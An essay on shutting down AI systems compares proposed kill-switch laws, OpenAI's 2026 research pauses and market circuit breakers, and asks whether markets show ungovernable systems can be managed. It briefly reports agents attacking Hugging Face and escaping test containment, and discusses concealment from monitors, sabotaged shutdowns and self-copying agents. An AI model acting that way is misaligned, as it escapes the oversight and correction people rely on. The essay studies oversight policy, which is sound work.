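As people come to depend on an AI service, the risk of harm needed to justify shutting it down can rise. If officials thought there was a 5% chance of harm, they should close the service in its first year, but perhaps not in its third, when hospitals use it to schedule operations. Both decisions could be reasonable, and the public would still be exposed to a growing risk. Preparation can make a shutdown less disruptive, for example if a hospital can return to an older model or to paper for a week. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, advises organisations to plan for a shutdown because one could disrupt work around the world. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall that companies without the right policies in advance "have no prayer" of making a kill switch work.

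The last two rows concern who decides. A developer loses all its revenue during a closure but would usually pay for only part of the harm to other people, so it has reason to wait for stronger evidence than the public would want. Competition, one of the disincentives that Vermeer described to Hall, gives it more reason to wait if customers who leave during the closure don't come back. A rule that applied to every developer would reduce this competitive disadvantage. That may be partly why Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, raised the idea of mandatory kill switches in September 2026.

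False alarms matter because dangerous days are rare. Suppose that one day in 1,000 is dangerous, and that a monitor raises the alarm on 90% of dangerous days and 2% of safe ones. In 100,000 days, it raises 90 true alarms and 1,998 false ones, so only about 4.3% of alarms are true. The operator should still close the service at every alarm in the starting case, but not in the hospital case. If the false alarm rate rises from 2% to 5%, only 1.8% of alarms are true, and the operator should no longer close the service even in the starting case. The calculation also leaves out how hard it may be for an employee who has closed the service for twenty false alarms to propose closing it again.

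A cheap pause removes much of this difficulty. Suppose that pausing the service for an hour costs 10 million dollars and reveals whether the danger is real, so that the operator closes the service only if it is. Pausing is better than carrying on when

0.01 + p × 1 < p × 50, or p > 0.02%

This is a hundredth of the original threshold. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alarms similarly makes stopping the default when nobody is sure, although the activity can continue in the meantime.

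### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its own work twice in the late summer of 2026. On 18 August, the month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, Axios reported. A second, broader pause followed after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The work resumed under new conditions, which *Managing frontier AI risk* describes. OpenAI now keeps frontier training off the internet and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A model also has to pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

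The September pause is encouraging because the company stopped valuable work over a failed barrier rather than waiting for a disaster. It is weaker evidence that a developer would shut down a profitable product. Both pauses concerned research, so the main drawback was delay, and customers could keep using the models they already paid for.

The delay may also have carried less competitive risk than usual. About a week before the September pause, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI progress needed to slow down, and Hall reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly backed the call. A company has less to fear from a pause when its rivals are also calling for a slowdown, though nothing obliged those rivals to wait. OpenAI also decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to resume.

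When Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 in June, paying customers lost a working product. The company acted after a government order about who could use the model, not because it had judged the model dangerous.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

The most detailed American proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July. It would apply to companies that offer an AI system to others through a hosted service or similar means and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, if developing the system took computing power worth more than $100 million. A company that only published its system's weights would probably fall outside the Act, though the government would update the definitions every year. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of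 the Department of Homeland Security, would write the detailed rules, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after any of four kinds of incident:

- somebody or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system behaves in an unintended way that kills at least 10 people or causes at least 100 million dollars of damage;
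- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitor or a shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the Act calls a loss of control.

The order would have to be proportionate, and could range from suspending one account to shutting down the whole system. The company would have to carry it out and notify users, and officials would verify that it had complied. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

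A company that ignored an order could be fined up to 20 million dollars a day. In the worked example, closing for ten days would cost the company 1 billion dollars, or 100 million a day, so it would save money by staying open and paying the fine. The government could also sue, which would probably worry the company more.

Another difficulty is that the definitions exclude anything that happens during "structured testing", and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test. OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applies, and officials could answer that another company's private records were never part of the test. The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that an incident "has occurred", so the Act would prevent a disaster only if a warning sign, such as concealment, came first and somebody noticed it.

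### What is in force and what is proposed

The AI Kill Switch Act is not law, and Hall found it still in committee in mid-September. McEachran describes two later bills. The Stop Rogue AI Act of 15 September would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for controlling AI agents, and Tom Kean Jr introduced the AI Emergency Button Act on 24 September. By early December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* in *Transformer*, Congress was also considering three broader proposals, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

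California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an AI executive order on 18 September. It revived parts of SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). The order called for recommendations and did not itself require any company to build a shutoff switch. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) lists a mandatory emergency shutoff among the ideas that a panel of four experts would consider.

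The recommendations followed on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies should have to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state's power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system itself, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). This power would need new legislation, which lawmakers can propose when they return on 7 December. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law".

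California already has SB 53, enacted in September 2025. Its main duties require large developers to publish safety frameworks, assess catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). These duties help officials learn about a danger, but do not give them the power to switch anything off.

The European Union has gone further. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the European market. The Commission can also ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. These powers apply to the supply of models in Europe, so a provider could withdraw a model there and keep running it elsewhere.

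They may also miss dangerous research. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers the tests from which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents escaped. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, perhaps within the month. Those investigations could settle whether the exemption applies.

The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September, as Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The quotation in the headline, which ends "created in the US", is a serious objection to a kill switch in any country that mostly uses foreign models. Britain could block a model at home, but that would give little protection against harm that began on servers in Virginia. The objection is much weaker in California, where some of the largest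 developers are based.

### The case against a government switch

Feldgoise and colleagues warn that broader interventions may cause more disruption. Even an order with a narrow aim can have a broad effect, as the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 showed. The AI Kill Switch Act tries to avoid this by requiring companies to have, before any emergency, a way to suspend particular accounts. It also directs officials to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and milder steps, including slowing a system down, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version.

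Officials could also misuse the power, for example to punish a company that had criticised them. The Act's definition of a loss of control requires no minimum amount of damage, and every day agents do things nobody intended. If companies run millions of agents, an official who wanted a pretext could probably find one. The order would still have to be proportionate, and the official would have to justify it to Congress and perhaps to a court. These safeguards are real but slow. Since an appeal to the Secretary would not suspend the order, a company could lose many customers before a judge ruled the order unlawful. Clearer triggers would help. According to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, current proposals leave it unclear what evidence would justify a shutdown and whether anyone has tested the procedure.

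Another objection is that a switch gives attackers a new target. This is a strong argument against switches built into chips, but a weaker one against the AI Kill Switch Act. Under the Act, officials would send an order, and the company's own staff would carry it out with controls that a careful developer needs anyway. An attacker might forge an order, but the staff could phone the agency to check.

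The best argument for outside authority is the gap between the thresholds in the table. If the public would want a system stopped at a 2% chance of disaster and its developer would wait for 20% or 60%, somebody other than the developer should be able to decide. But officials might also hesitate too long, because an outage they caused would be much more visible than a disaster they averted. After a well-publicised accident, they might instead order shutdowns too readily.

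Officials would also usually learn about an emergency later than the company. The AI Kill Switch Act would give developers 15 days to report an incident, the same as California's current rules. The state's panel wants to cut this to 48 hours, which would be much better but still slow compared with agents that act every few seconds. So a government order would seldom be the first response to an emergency. It would be most useful when a developer already knew about the danger and had decided to keep going.

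## How are markets and other systems without an off switch controlled?

A market is a distributed system, in which many parts do the work and no single part runs the whole or can stop it. A government can order a company to shut down an AI model that the company runs, but nobody could carry out an order to shut down the world's wheat market. People have still found ways to halt parts of distributed systems and to control them while they run.

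### Knowledge that nobody holds

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that an economy depends on far more knowledge than any one mind or office could gather, and that prices let people use this knowledge without having to share it. Farrell (2023), in *Shoggoths amongst us*, explains the idea with car batteries. A battery maker needs to know what lithium costs but not how anyone mines it, and a car maker only needs to know the price of the battery. If a flood closes a large lithium mine, the price goes up. Battery makers around the world then use less lithium and other mines have a reason to dig more, even though most of the people involved never hear about the flood.

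Herbert Simon, an economist who also helped to found AI research, explained why people need arrangements like this. The world is too complicated for anyone to work out the best choice, so people settle for one that is good enough, which Simon called satisficing. Institutions help by dividing a problem among many people, each with a limited ability to solve it. Farrell and Shalizi's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute builds on this idea. Simon studied computer programs, government offices and economies as the same kind of artefact, built by people to represent and act on their surroundings.

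Shalizi had made the comparison more dramatically in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010). He described markets and modern bureaucracies as vast, inhuman systems of information-processing, communication and control that draw in more and more of the world. He called this tendency a "drive" because "purpose" and "agenda" sounded too human. Markets can spread without anyone intending it, for example when enough shop owners open second branches to get more customers.

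Farrell and Shalizi now call such systems social technologies, arrangements that gather and condense information so that many people can coordinate. Condensing information leaves some of it out, which can make some people richer and others poorer. They take an example from the historian William Cronon. Traders in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. Suppose the top grade required a quality score of 90. The owner of a grain elevator could buy one load that scored 98 and another that scored 82 at a lower price, mix them, and sell everything as top grade. Farmers felt cheated but had trouble explaining how such a technical-looking system was cheating them.

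### Opacity, bad data and missing prices

In *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*, Danzig (2022), a former US Navy secretary, argues that all three reduce a complicated world to a few standard inputs, such as prices or boxes on a form, and find patterns in them without understanding their causes. This is slightly inaccurate for markets, since many traders think hard about causes before they buy, but the price doesn't record their reasons.

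One result is that markets are hard to understand. Newspapers explain the previous day's share prices every morning, and their explanations often conflict. Danzig points out that if people could predict what a market would do, they wouldn't need the market. How much people need to understand a market depends on their role. A shopper can buy milk without knowing why it costs what it does, but an official whose job is to prevent a financial crisis needs to know a lot about how banks set their prices and what they owe each other.

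These systems also depend on the data people give them. Bureaucracies mostly get data by demanding it, and markets by paying people to act on what they know. Data gathered either way can be badly wrong. Farrell and Shalizi mention the provincial statistics of Maoist China, which exaggerated harvests. The central authorities took grain based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. Local officials had strong reasons to report good harvests, and the people who knew the truth had no safe way to report it.

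Finally, what a system rewards can drift away from what people want. Danzig notes that enthusiasts first praised markets and bureaucracies as neutral and efficient, and that failures later exposed the values built into them, including whose losses were left out. Carbon dioxide is probably the largest example. Suppose a power company saves $20 by choosing a process that emits an extra tonne, which does $100 of damage to people around the world. If the company doesn't have to pay for the damage, it will favor the cheaper process. The company, its customers and its shareholders can all act sensibly by their own standards and still warm the planet without intending to.

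Governments can change this without closing the electricity market. A carbon tax of $100 a tonne would make the cleaner process $80 cheaper, and the company would switch without any official telling it how. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896, but Finland introduced the first carbon tax only in 1990, and most of the world's emissions still carry no carbon price. Governments have to agree to such a tax, and the companies that would pay it have a strong reason to object.

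### Halting the American stock market

The United States can halt nearly all of its share trading at once. The exchanges adopted the first rules for this in 1988, after the Dow Jones index of large companies lost more than a fifth of its value in one day in October 1987. Under the current rules, set out in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2021), trading halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, a broader index, falls 7% from the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%. Each of these two halts can happen only once a day, and not after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

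Before 2020, market-wide halts had happened on only one day, in 1997. In March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread, four halts occurred in eight trading days, all at the 7% level. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) gives the times and results.

| Date | Time of the 7% fall | Change in the S&P 500 by the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −7.6% |
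| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −5.2% |

The halts work because the exchanges share a data system that checks the index every second. When the index crossed the threshold, the system sent a message, and the exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds. They also stopped trading in about 900,000 kinds of options, which are contracts to buy or sell shares at a set price, and cancelled about 5,000 options trades that came in too late.

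The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which trades futures on the same index, did not receive that data feed. Even with a shared rule and more than thirty years to prepare, its staff learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped trading by hand about a minute later. About 4,400 contracts were traded in those gaps.

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had worked as intended, because prices swung less once trading resumed. The success was modest, since on three of the four days the index ended the day lower than when trading stopped. The halts gave people 15 minutes to think and prepare orders, but could not change the bad news behind the falls. The index rose 6% on 17 March, when the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, announced emergency lending and the White House backed payments to individuals.

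Representatives of the exchanges and of FINRA, the body through which the securities industry oversees brokerage firms, wrote the report with advice from large trading firms, so it was not an independent assessment. Another study that found the halts effective came from the World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body. It is also impossible to rerun those four days without the halts to see what difference they made. Still, the halts do not seem to have caused panic or driven traders away, as some had feared, since the auctions that restarted trading attracted roughly normal amounts of business.

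### Five seconds in May 2010

A much shorter pause may have done more on 6 May 2010. In that afternoon's "flash crash", the Dow fell by almost 1,000 points in minutes and then recovered most of the loss. Part of the trouble began when a fund manager's program started to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

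This rule created a feedback loop. If 40,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would sell 3,600 in the next. High-speed trading firms bought many of these contracts and resold them, often to each other, which raised the volume without bringing in anyone who wanted to keep the contracts. If the volume doubled to 80,000, the program would sell 7,200 in the next minute.

At 2:45:28 p.m., the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed no trades, according to the Institute for Financial Markets (2011). The software is meant to prevent falling prices from setting off automatic sell orders that push prices down further. The pause came at the lowest price of the day. When trading resumed, more buyers appeared, and the price steadied and then rose.

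The original seller had not stopped. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, an account of the official findings, reports that the program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and continued until 2:51. It sold the remaining 40,000 or so in about six minutes, faster than before, while the price was rising. The pause left the cause of the fall in place, but it seems to have interrupted the loop long enough for people and programs with money to spend to detect that prices were far too low.

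One event can't prove that the pause caused the recovery, because buyers might have come back anyway. But individual shares had no comparable pause across all the exchanges, and they went through a second crisis that began at about the same time. Some traded for a penny, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. The following month, regulators approved five-minute halts for any S&P 500 share whose price moved by 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

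A five-second pause suits a problem that automated trading itself has caused and that disappears once somebody looks at it. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but could be too short if the market were reacting to important news. In March 2020, for example, five seconds would not have been long enough for anyone to learn anything new about the virus.

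### When New York closed for four months

The longest halt in American share trading began on 31 July 1914, as Europe went to war. Investors everywhere wanted to sell, and with the other major exchanges closed, New York was about to become the only place they could. *The New York Stock Exchange in the Crisis of 1914* (Noble, 1915), written by the exchange's president, describes brokers gathering on the floor while the governors met upstairs. Noble had told the employee who rang the opening gong each morning not to ring it without his personal order. The governors voted to close the exchange minutes before it was due to open.

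The exchange could easily close its own building, but to stop trading in general it needed the help of people it did not control. The regional exchanges closed too. Auctioneers in four cities agreed not to sell securities, and most newspapers agreed not to print prices, since a published low price could frighten both investors and the banks that had lent them money. Noble praised all of them for their loyalty.

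Within two weeks, a crowd was trading shares in New Street, behind the exchange. *What Happened to Liquidity When World War I Shut the NYSE?* (Silber, 2003) reconstructs this market from the exchange's own records. About 35 brokers took part at its height. Trading in the autumn averaged between 8,000 and 12,000 shares a day, with perhaps 40,000 on some days in October. The same stocks had traded about 250,000 shares a day on the exchange in the month before it closed. The closure therefore cut average daily trading by roughly 95% but did not end it.

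The exchange tried to compete with New Street by letting members trade through its own clearing house, at prices no lower than those of 30 July. Sellers went to New Street when prices there fell below that floor, and business returned to the clearing house when they rose again. Despite the press blackout, the *Morning Telegraph*, a theatre and horse-racing paper, published New Street's prices, and the exchange's committee pasted them into its files. Noble disliked the outside market but admitted that, if it stayed small and quiet, it "furnished a safety valve".

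Silber also argues that New Street helped the exchange stay closed until 12 December by letting people who badly needed to sell do so, which relieved the pressure to reopen. On this view, a complete stop might have been much shorter, because it would have hurt more people.

It is less clear that the closure prevented a disaster. Noble was sure that half an hour of trading on 31 July would have ruined brokers and banks across the country. But in *Birth of the Federal Reserve* (2003), Silber found that New Street's prices at the end of August were almost the same as on 30 July, and in September were only about 2.5% lower. He thinks the government wanted the exchange shut to keep foreigners from selling shares and taking the proceeds home in gold before the new Federal Reserve opened. He also thinks emergency currency did far more than the closure to prevent a banking panic. Banks had permission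 to issue over $1 billion of it and needed less than $400 million.

The closure also deprived people of information. Campaigners had wanted for years to abolish the cotton exchanges, which they accused of pushing down the price farmers received. When all of those exchanges closed in 1914, growers had no reliable way to tell what their cotton was worth, and according to Noble, nobody opposed the reopening. He had an obvious interest in telling this story, but the problem was real, because a halt that stops bad trades also removes the price information people rely on.

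### Bitcoin after China's ban

The New York exchange had the cooperation of other exchanges, but China had no such help when it tried to get rid of Bitcoin mining in 2021. Bitcoin is a digital currency with no central operator. Thousands of computers keep copies of the same record of payments, and computers called miners compete to add the next block of payments by guessing numbers until one passes a test. The winner receives new coins.

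The software makes the test harder or easier after every 2,016 blocks, so that a block takes about ten minutes on average. If half of the mining computers disappeared, blocks would take about twenty minutes until the next adjustment, which would make the test half as hard and bring the time back to ten. The system can therefore keep running after losing a large share of its computers, without anyone deciding what to do.

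In May and June 2021, Chinese authorities ordered Bitcoin mining businesses to close. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group, estimated that China's share of the world's mining power fell from 44% in May to zero in July. In early July, the difficulty of the test fell by about 28%. Mining firms moved machines abroad or sold them, and by August the United States had the largest share, about 35%. Total mining power had recovered by around the end of the year. People could make Bitcoin payments throughout, though some took longer.

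The ban closed the large mining businesses that operated openly in China, which may have been most of what the government wanted. But the Cambridge group's estimate for China was back at about a fifth of the world total by January 2022, so many miners had probably carried on in secret. The estimates rely on the apparent location of miners' internet connections, which miners can disguise, so the true figure may never have reached zero. A country that acts alone can drive such an activity into hiding or abroad. Ending it everywhere would require nearly all countries to act, but each would gain some business by refusing.

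### Control while the system runs

Most control over markets happens while they are open, and the methods tend to make up for each other's weaknesses. The simplest method is disclosure. American companies that sell shares to the public have to publish accounts in a standard form, so that investors can compare companies and avoid bad ones. Investors can then see part of an opaque system without anyone having to understand all of it.

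A company can lie in its accounts, however, so disclosure rules need to be backed by legal liability. A 1933 law lets investors sue a company, its directors and the banks that sold its shares over false statements in the documents for a new share offering. Nobody has to approve the investment in advance. The threat of a lawsuit gives the people who know the facts a reason to check them.

Liability stops working when the possible harm is larger than what the responsible party owns. Suppose a bank's owners have $5 billion in it, and the bank can make a bet with a 95% chance of gaining $1 billion and a 5% chance of losing $100 billion. The bet's expected value for everyone combined is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 100, or about −$4 billion. But the owners can't lose more than their $5 billion, so its expected value for them is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 5, or +$0.7 billion. They may therefore take the bet, and if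 it fails, other people bear the remaining $95 billion of the loss.

Insurance can cover losses of this kind and also change behaviour. Before the 1930s, a rumour that a bank was in trouble could destroy it, because depositors rushed to withdraw their money before the others. President Roosevelt closed every American bank for about a week in March 1933 and let the sounder ones reopen after officials inspected them. From 1934, federal insurance protected small deposits, so most depositors no longer had a reason to run. About 4,000 banks failed in 1933 and nine in 1934. Failures fell partly because the weakest banks had already gone, but runs on ordinary banks stayed rare for decades.

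Insured depositors have little reason to care whether their bank is reckless, so bank supervisors inspect the books, restrict risky lending and can remove managers. They can also shut down a single bank, usually on a Friday, and have another bank reopen its branches on Monday. Customers keep their accounts, and the rest of the banking system is barely affected. This works because officials prepare the steps well in advance.

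Danzig thinks the way organisations supervise officials is a better model for evolving machines than a single test before use. An organisation trains and tests a new official, then keeps checking the official's work and extends or withdraws authority depending on the results. The supervisors also answer to courts, auditors and legislatures.

Competition adds another check. People can compare firms' results, customers can leave a bank that treats them badly, and the failure of one firm matters less when others can do its work. But competition helps only when customers can tell good firms from bad ones, and when a firm can't win business by hiding risks that somebody else will bear.

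Danzig writes that these methods took centuries to develop, and those in American finance alone took most of a century. Trading in New York dates from 1792, but the Federal Reserve dates from 1914, national disclosure rules and deposit insurance from the 1930s, market-wide halts from 1988, and halts for single shares from 2010. Nearly all of these controls came after a crisis. The exchanges treated their rules for market-wide halts as a pilot from 2012, and asked to make them permanent only in 2021, after using them four times.

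### How the controls failed in 2008

By 2008 the United States had all of these methods, but they failed to prevent the worst financial crisis since the 1930s. Lenders had made many mortgage loans to people who were unlikely to repay them. Banks bundled the loans into securities, then built further securities out of those. Danzig notes that many people blamed the crisis on how hard these products were to understand and on much looser regulation of bonds and credit than of shares.

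Disclosure failed because the most important summary, the credit rating, was wrong. Few investors could examine thousands of mortgages, so they relied on grades from rating agencies, much as grain buyers had relied on grades in Chicago. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities to which it had given its top grade in 2006. Competition made the problem worse because the banks that created the securities paid for the ratings, so an agency that was too strict risked losing customers to a more lenient one.

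Contracts that resembled insurance also failed. The insurer AIG had promised to cover losses on many of these securities, but the law did not treat the contracts as insurance, and AIG had not set aside enough money to honour them. The government eventually committed more than $180 billion to keep it from collapsing. Liability gave little protection because the losses far exceeded what the firms that caused them could pay. Supervisors had the power to investigate much of this but often did not use it. The commission concluded in 2011 that the crisis was avoidable.

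The worst weeks of the 2008 financial crisis began on 15 September, when the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. The Reserve Primary Fund, a money-market fund that many people treated as being as safe as a bank account, held $785 million of Lehman's debt. On 16 September it announced that its shares were worth less than the dollar investors had paid for each, and investors rushed to take money out of similar funds. Banks became afraid to lend to each other because none could be sure who would fail next.

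By then, too much of the credit market had stopped, and officials were trying to restart it. The Treasury guaranteed money-market funds, the Federal Reserve lent enormous sums, and Congress approved up to $700 billion to support the banks. In July 2010, almost two years after Lehman failed, the Dodd-Frank Act gave regulators a procedure for closing a very large financial firm in an orderly way. It also required the biggest banks to write plans for their own shutdown.

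## Does the comparison with markets make AI agents less worrying?

After the 2008 crisis, people went on living with a financial system that nobody could switch off. This might seem a reason to worry less about powerful AI, since people have already survived this kind of problem.

### The argument and the people behind it

In steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Markets are more powerful than any person, have no human purposes and have no off switch.
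2. People have nevertheless governed them tolerably well.
3. An AI system that nobody could switch off would resemble a market in the ways that matter for control.
4. So it would pose a familiar kind of problem, which people could probably also manage tolerably well.

The best-known writers on the comparison mostly use it for something else. Farrell and Shalizi use it to explain what present AI is, which doesn't commit them to line 3. The economist Glen Weyl, of Microsoft Research, goes further. In a November 2025 talk reported in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he said that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, because each can do things no person can do alone.

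However, Weyl thinks digital systems become dangerous when engineers separate them from people, because they then lose the feedback that keeps them stable. His example of good feedback is Japanese manufacturing after the Second World War, where factory workers received selected information about the whole production process and used it to improve their own step. An agent that works alone for a week would lack such feedback, so Weyl's version of the comparison offers little reassurance about the machines that worry Russell.

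In *I Think, Therefore AI* (2015), the computer scientist Danny Hillis described governments and corporations as "ambitious semi-autonomous constructions" that have developed goals of their own. People could not feed themselves without these organisations, he wrote, and thinking machines will be "like that, only more so". In *Emergences* (2019), he added that neither founders, shareholders, employees nor customers control a large corporation, and urged people to work on controlling these existing superintelligences before hypothetical ones. His argument gives people reason to worry more about corporations, but it doesn't make AI less worrying.

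Gopnik came closest to the reassuring conclusion, in the discussion after Hillis's talk. She accepted that corporations and states are superhuman in some respects, an idea she credited to the historian David Runciman. But she said that people became healthier and had fewer accidents as these organisations grew, and she asked what had changed since Josiah Wedgwood ran his pottery works in 1780. Seth Lloyd replied that the average English person's height, nutrition and life expectancy fell between 1730 and 1850, as people left the countryside to work ninety hours a week in factories.

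Both may be right, since they were describing different stretches of time. But Lloyd's reply makes line 2 less comforting, because a correction that takes a century comes too late for most of the people who needed it. Line 2 also proves less than it seems to. The history of markets suggests that power, opacity and the lack of an off switch are not enough by themselves to destroy a society, but not that a system with further properties as well would be safe, so the argument depends on line 3.

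### Control without full understanding

Hillis argues that no individual can control a corporation, citing Ashby's law of requisite variety, which he says means that a controller needs as many states as the thing it controls. If he were right, nobody could control a complicated AI system either, and people would have been wrong to think they ever governed markets.

The law is less demanding than this. Suppose that 12 different disturbances can hit a company and its supervisor has 3 possible responses. If a given response always produces different results for different disturbances, the supervisor cannot reduce the number of possible results below 12 ÷ 3 = 4. That is enough control if all four results are acceptable, but not if only one is. Bank supervisors mainly want a bank to stay solvent and honest, which it can do in many ways.

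The limit does not apply to a shutdown, because a shutdown has the same result whatever the disturbance. An off switch is therefore most valuable for the systems people understand least, and lacking one would matter more for an opaque AI agent than for a simple machine.

### People who can refuse

When the price of wheat rises, people still have to plant more, drive it to the port and load it on a ship. Any of them can refuse, go on strike or tell a journalist what the cargo really contains. These actions limit what a market can do, and everyone else can learn from them that something is wrong.

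Hillis describes how companies have already weakened this protection. Employees could once ignore a policy that made no sense or was unkind. Companies now build the policy into their software, so employees often can't solve a customer's problem even if they want to. An AI agent could replace the employee altogether. A human travel agent might quietly waive a cancellation fee for a customer whose father has just died, whereas an AI agent trained to follow the fee policy might charge it every time.

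The protection can also weaken before anyone loses a job. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, predicts that workers will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. Such a team might win business because it is faster, even if its work no longer reflects what people value. A person who forwards whatever the assistant writes is still part of the process but does little to restrain it.

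This is a serious problem for line 3. Companies buy agents so that work can go on without a person at every step, and those people are a large part of why markets have been governable.

### Speed, plans and copies

Nick Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence. Speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. Collective superintelligence combines many minds, and quality superintelligence thinks better than people do. According to an introductory article by AISafety.info, corporations come closest to the collective kind, though Bostrom reserves that term for groups far more powerful than any today. A corporation can design every part of a smartphone because the work can be divided into pieces that a person can do. But no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent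 general relativity.

Bank supervisors can follow the reasoning of a bank's managers, given enough time and staff, because the managers think at about the same speed as they do and are about as clever. Share trading already moves faster than people can, and exchanges handle this with automatic pauses. An agent that did everything at that speed would spread the problem to activities that no exchange oversees. A system that thought better than its supervisors would be even harder to supervise, because they could not catch up by hiring more staff.

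Markets also lack a single plan. Buyers want low prices and sellers want high ones, and a company can profit by exposing a rival's fraud. People who want to evade the law together have to trust each other, and one of them often informs on the rest. An agent pursuing one goal does not have these internal conflicts.

The largest difference from markets may be that AI agents can be copied. A bakery that wants a second branch needs another oven and more staff, but an operator can start another instance of an agent in seconds. Every copy has the same faults. If five independent inspectors each miss a defect 10% of the time, the chance that all five miss it is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If the inspectors are five copies of one model that always miss the same cases, the chance is 1 in 10. The Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that when such copies agree, it looks like confirmation to a human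 operator. In a market, someone who notices that everyone else is wrong can make money from it.

The table compares these systems. The last column describes a hypothetical agent, since today's agents do not normally have access to their own weights.

| | World wheat market | Large company | Hosted AI agent | Agent that can copy its own weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can refuse to take part | Millions of growers, carriers and buyers | Employees, suppliers and customers | The model's provider, the operator and outside services | Whoever supplies its machines and power, if they notice |
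| Typical speed of action | Seasons for crops, fractions of a second for trades | Days to years | Seconds | Seconds |
| Single plan | No | Partly | Usually one assigned task | Possibly one shared by every copy |
| Time to add another | A season or more | Months | Seconds, if the operator allows it | As long as the file takes to transfer |
| One place to stop it | None | The owners or the government | The provider | None |

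The hosted agent is easier to stop than a wheat market, so comparing agents with markets makes today's commercial agents sound less controllable than they are. The comparison is weakest for systems like the one in the last column, the ones it is meant to reassure us about.

Even if AI only does what companies have always done, a little better, that improvement could be harmful. In the same discussion, Tom Griffiths said that companies pursue simplified objectives, such as holding people's attention, and that their inefficiency has limited the harm a flawed objective can do. Suppose that a debt collector's objective is to recover as much money as possible. Human staff can phone only some debtors and go home at six, but agents with the same objective could phone every debtor several times a day.

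### Where the comparison holds

Defenders of the comparison have good replies to some of these points. Corporations are among the most powerful participants in markets, and they plan, sometimes decades ahead, and can expand into a hundred countries. Governments have still taxed them, broken them up and held them liable, so a shared plan does not by itself put a system beyond control.

An individual's ability to refuse is also weaker than the wheat example suggests. A baker who thinks bread is too expensive for the poor can sell it at a loss, but will soon go out of business without having changed the price of flour. A refusal matters when many people join it or when the person refusing is hard to replace. Most individual objections have always had little effect on markets, yet people have still been able to control markets through laws and organised action.

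The most important reply is that AI also depends on people, for chips, electricity, buildings and repairs. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) uses a mathematical model of cooperation between humans and AI to examine how long this dependence would protect people. It finds that people keep their leverage only while the AI depends on things they control.

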